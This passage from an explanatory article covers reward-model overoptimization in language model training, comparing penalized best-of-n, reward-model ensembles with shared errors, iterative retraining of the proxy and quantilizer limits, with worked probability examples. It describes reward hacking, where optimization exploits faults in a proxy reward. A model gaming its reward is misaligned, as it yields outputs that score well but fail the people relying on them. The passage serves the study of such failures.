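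They tested the method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models and N = 8,192. With the smallest reward model, ordinary best-of-n lowered a small Phi-3 model's accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while their method raised it by 0.9%. Their method had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they chose the best penalty for it but not the best n for best-of-n.

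### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble can show where a proxy is unreliable, even if it can't identify every fault. A developer trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores, or subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Coste and colleagues found that this conservative scoring nearly eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n and reduced it under reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues, however, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, because the models in an ensemble can share the same errors.

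Suppose each of five reward models greatly overrates one output in 1,000, and the developer uses the lowest of the five scores. If the models' faults are independent, all five overrate the same output only once in 10¹⁵ draws. If a tenth of each model's faults are common to all five, this happens once in 10,000 draws. The failure then takes only about ten times as many draws to appear as it would with a single model, and adding more models with the same shared faults doesn't help.

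Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their models had different random starting points in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), not just in the later training on comparisons. Even then, the models in an ensemble shared errors, as image classifiers trained on similar data do.

### Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons

Developers can also move the region where the proxy is accurate. They optimize a little, collect new comparisons of the model's current outputs, and train a new proxy before continuing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback reduces overoptimization but is costly and often impractical.

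Optimizing in small steps helps because faults become more common, and so easier to find, before optimization goes further. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and each round of optimization makes it ten times as likely. After two rounds it occurs once in 1,000 outputs, so a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing it. People can then give it a low rating before the third round. A single step equivalent to all three rounds would raise the fault rate to 1% with no check along the way.

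This works only if people recognize the fault. It also requires testing current outputs each round, since a sample from the original model would probably miss the fault. The new proxy may have new faults, as the retrained image classifiers did. Gao and colleagues estimate, but have not tested, that the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### What a close limit costs

Limiting departure from the base distribution restricts good and bad outputs equally. If the base model would find an excellent answer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% can give it at most once in 10 million. Chemists screening drugs accept much stronger selection, taking roughly the top one in 100,000 molecules, because the best ones are so rare.

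Huang and colleagues prove that poor coverage of good outputs limits every method that relies only on sampled answers, their probabilities and an imperfect proxy. They measure coverage by a coefficient C, which is 1/p for a policy that always gives one answer with base probability p. If the proxy's root-mean-square error over the base distribution is ε, then for some true reward and proxy consistent with these figures, any method falls short of a policy with coefficient at most C by at least

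¼ × √C × ε

With true values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, this loss is 0.05 when C = 100 and 0.5 when C = 10,000. A more accurate proxy, or a base model that produces good answers more often, can reduce the loss, but better selection can't remove it.

How safe a limit is also depends on the base distribution. If 5% of the base model's outputs are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 10% guarantees only that at most half of its outputs will be harmful. Even with no optimization, 5% of outputs would be harmful. A tighter limit would then keep the model closer to behaviour that people wanted to change.
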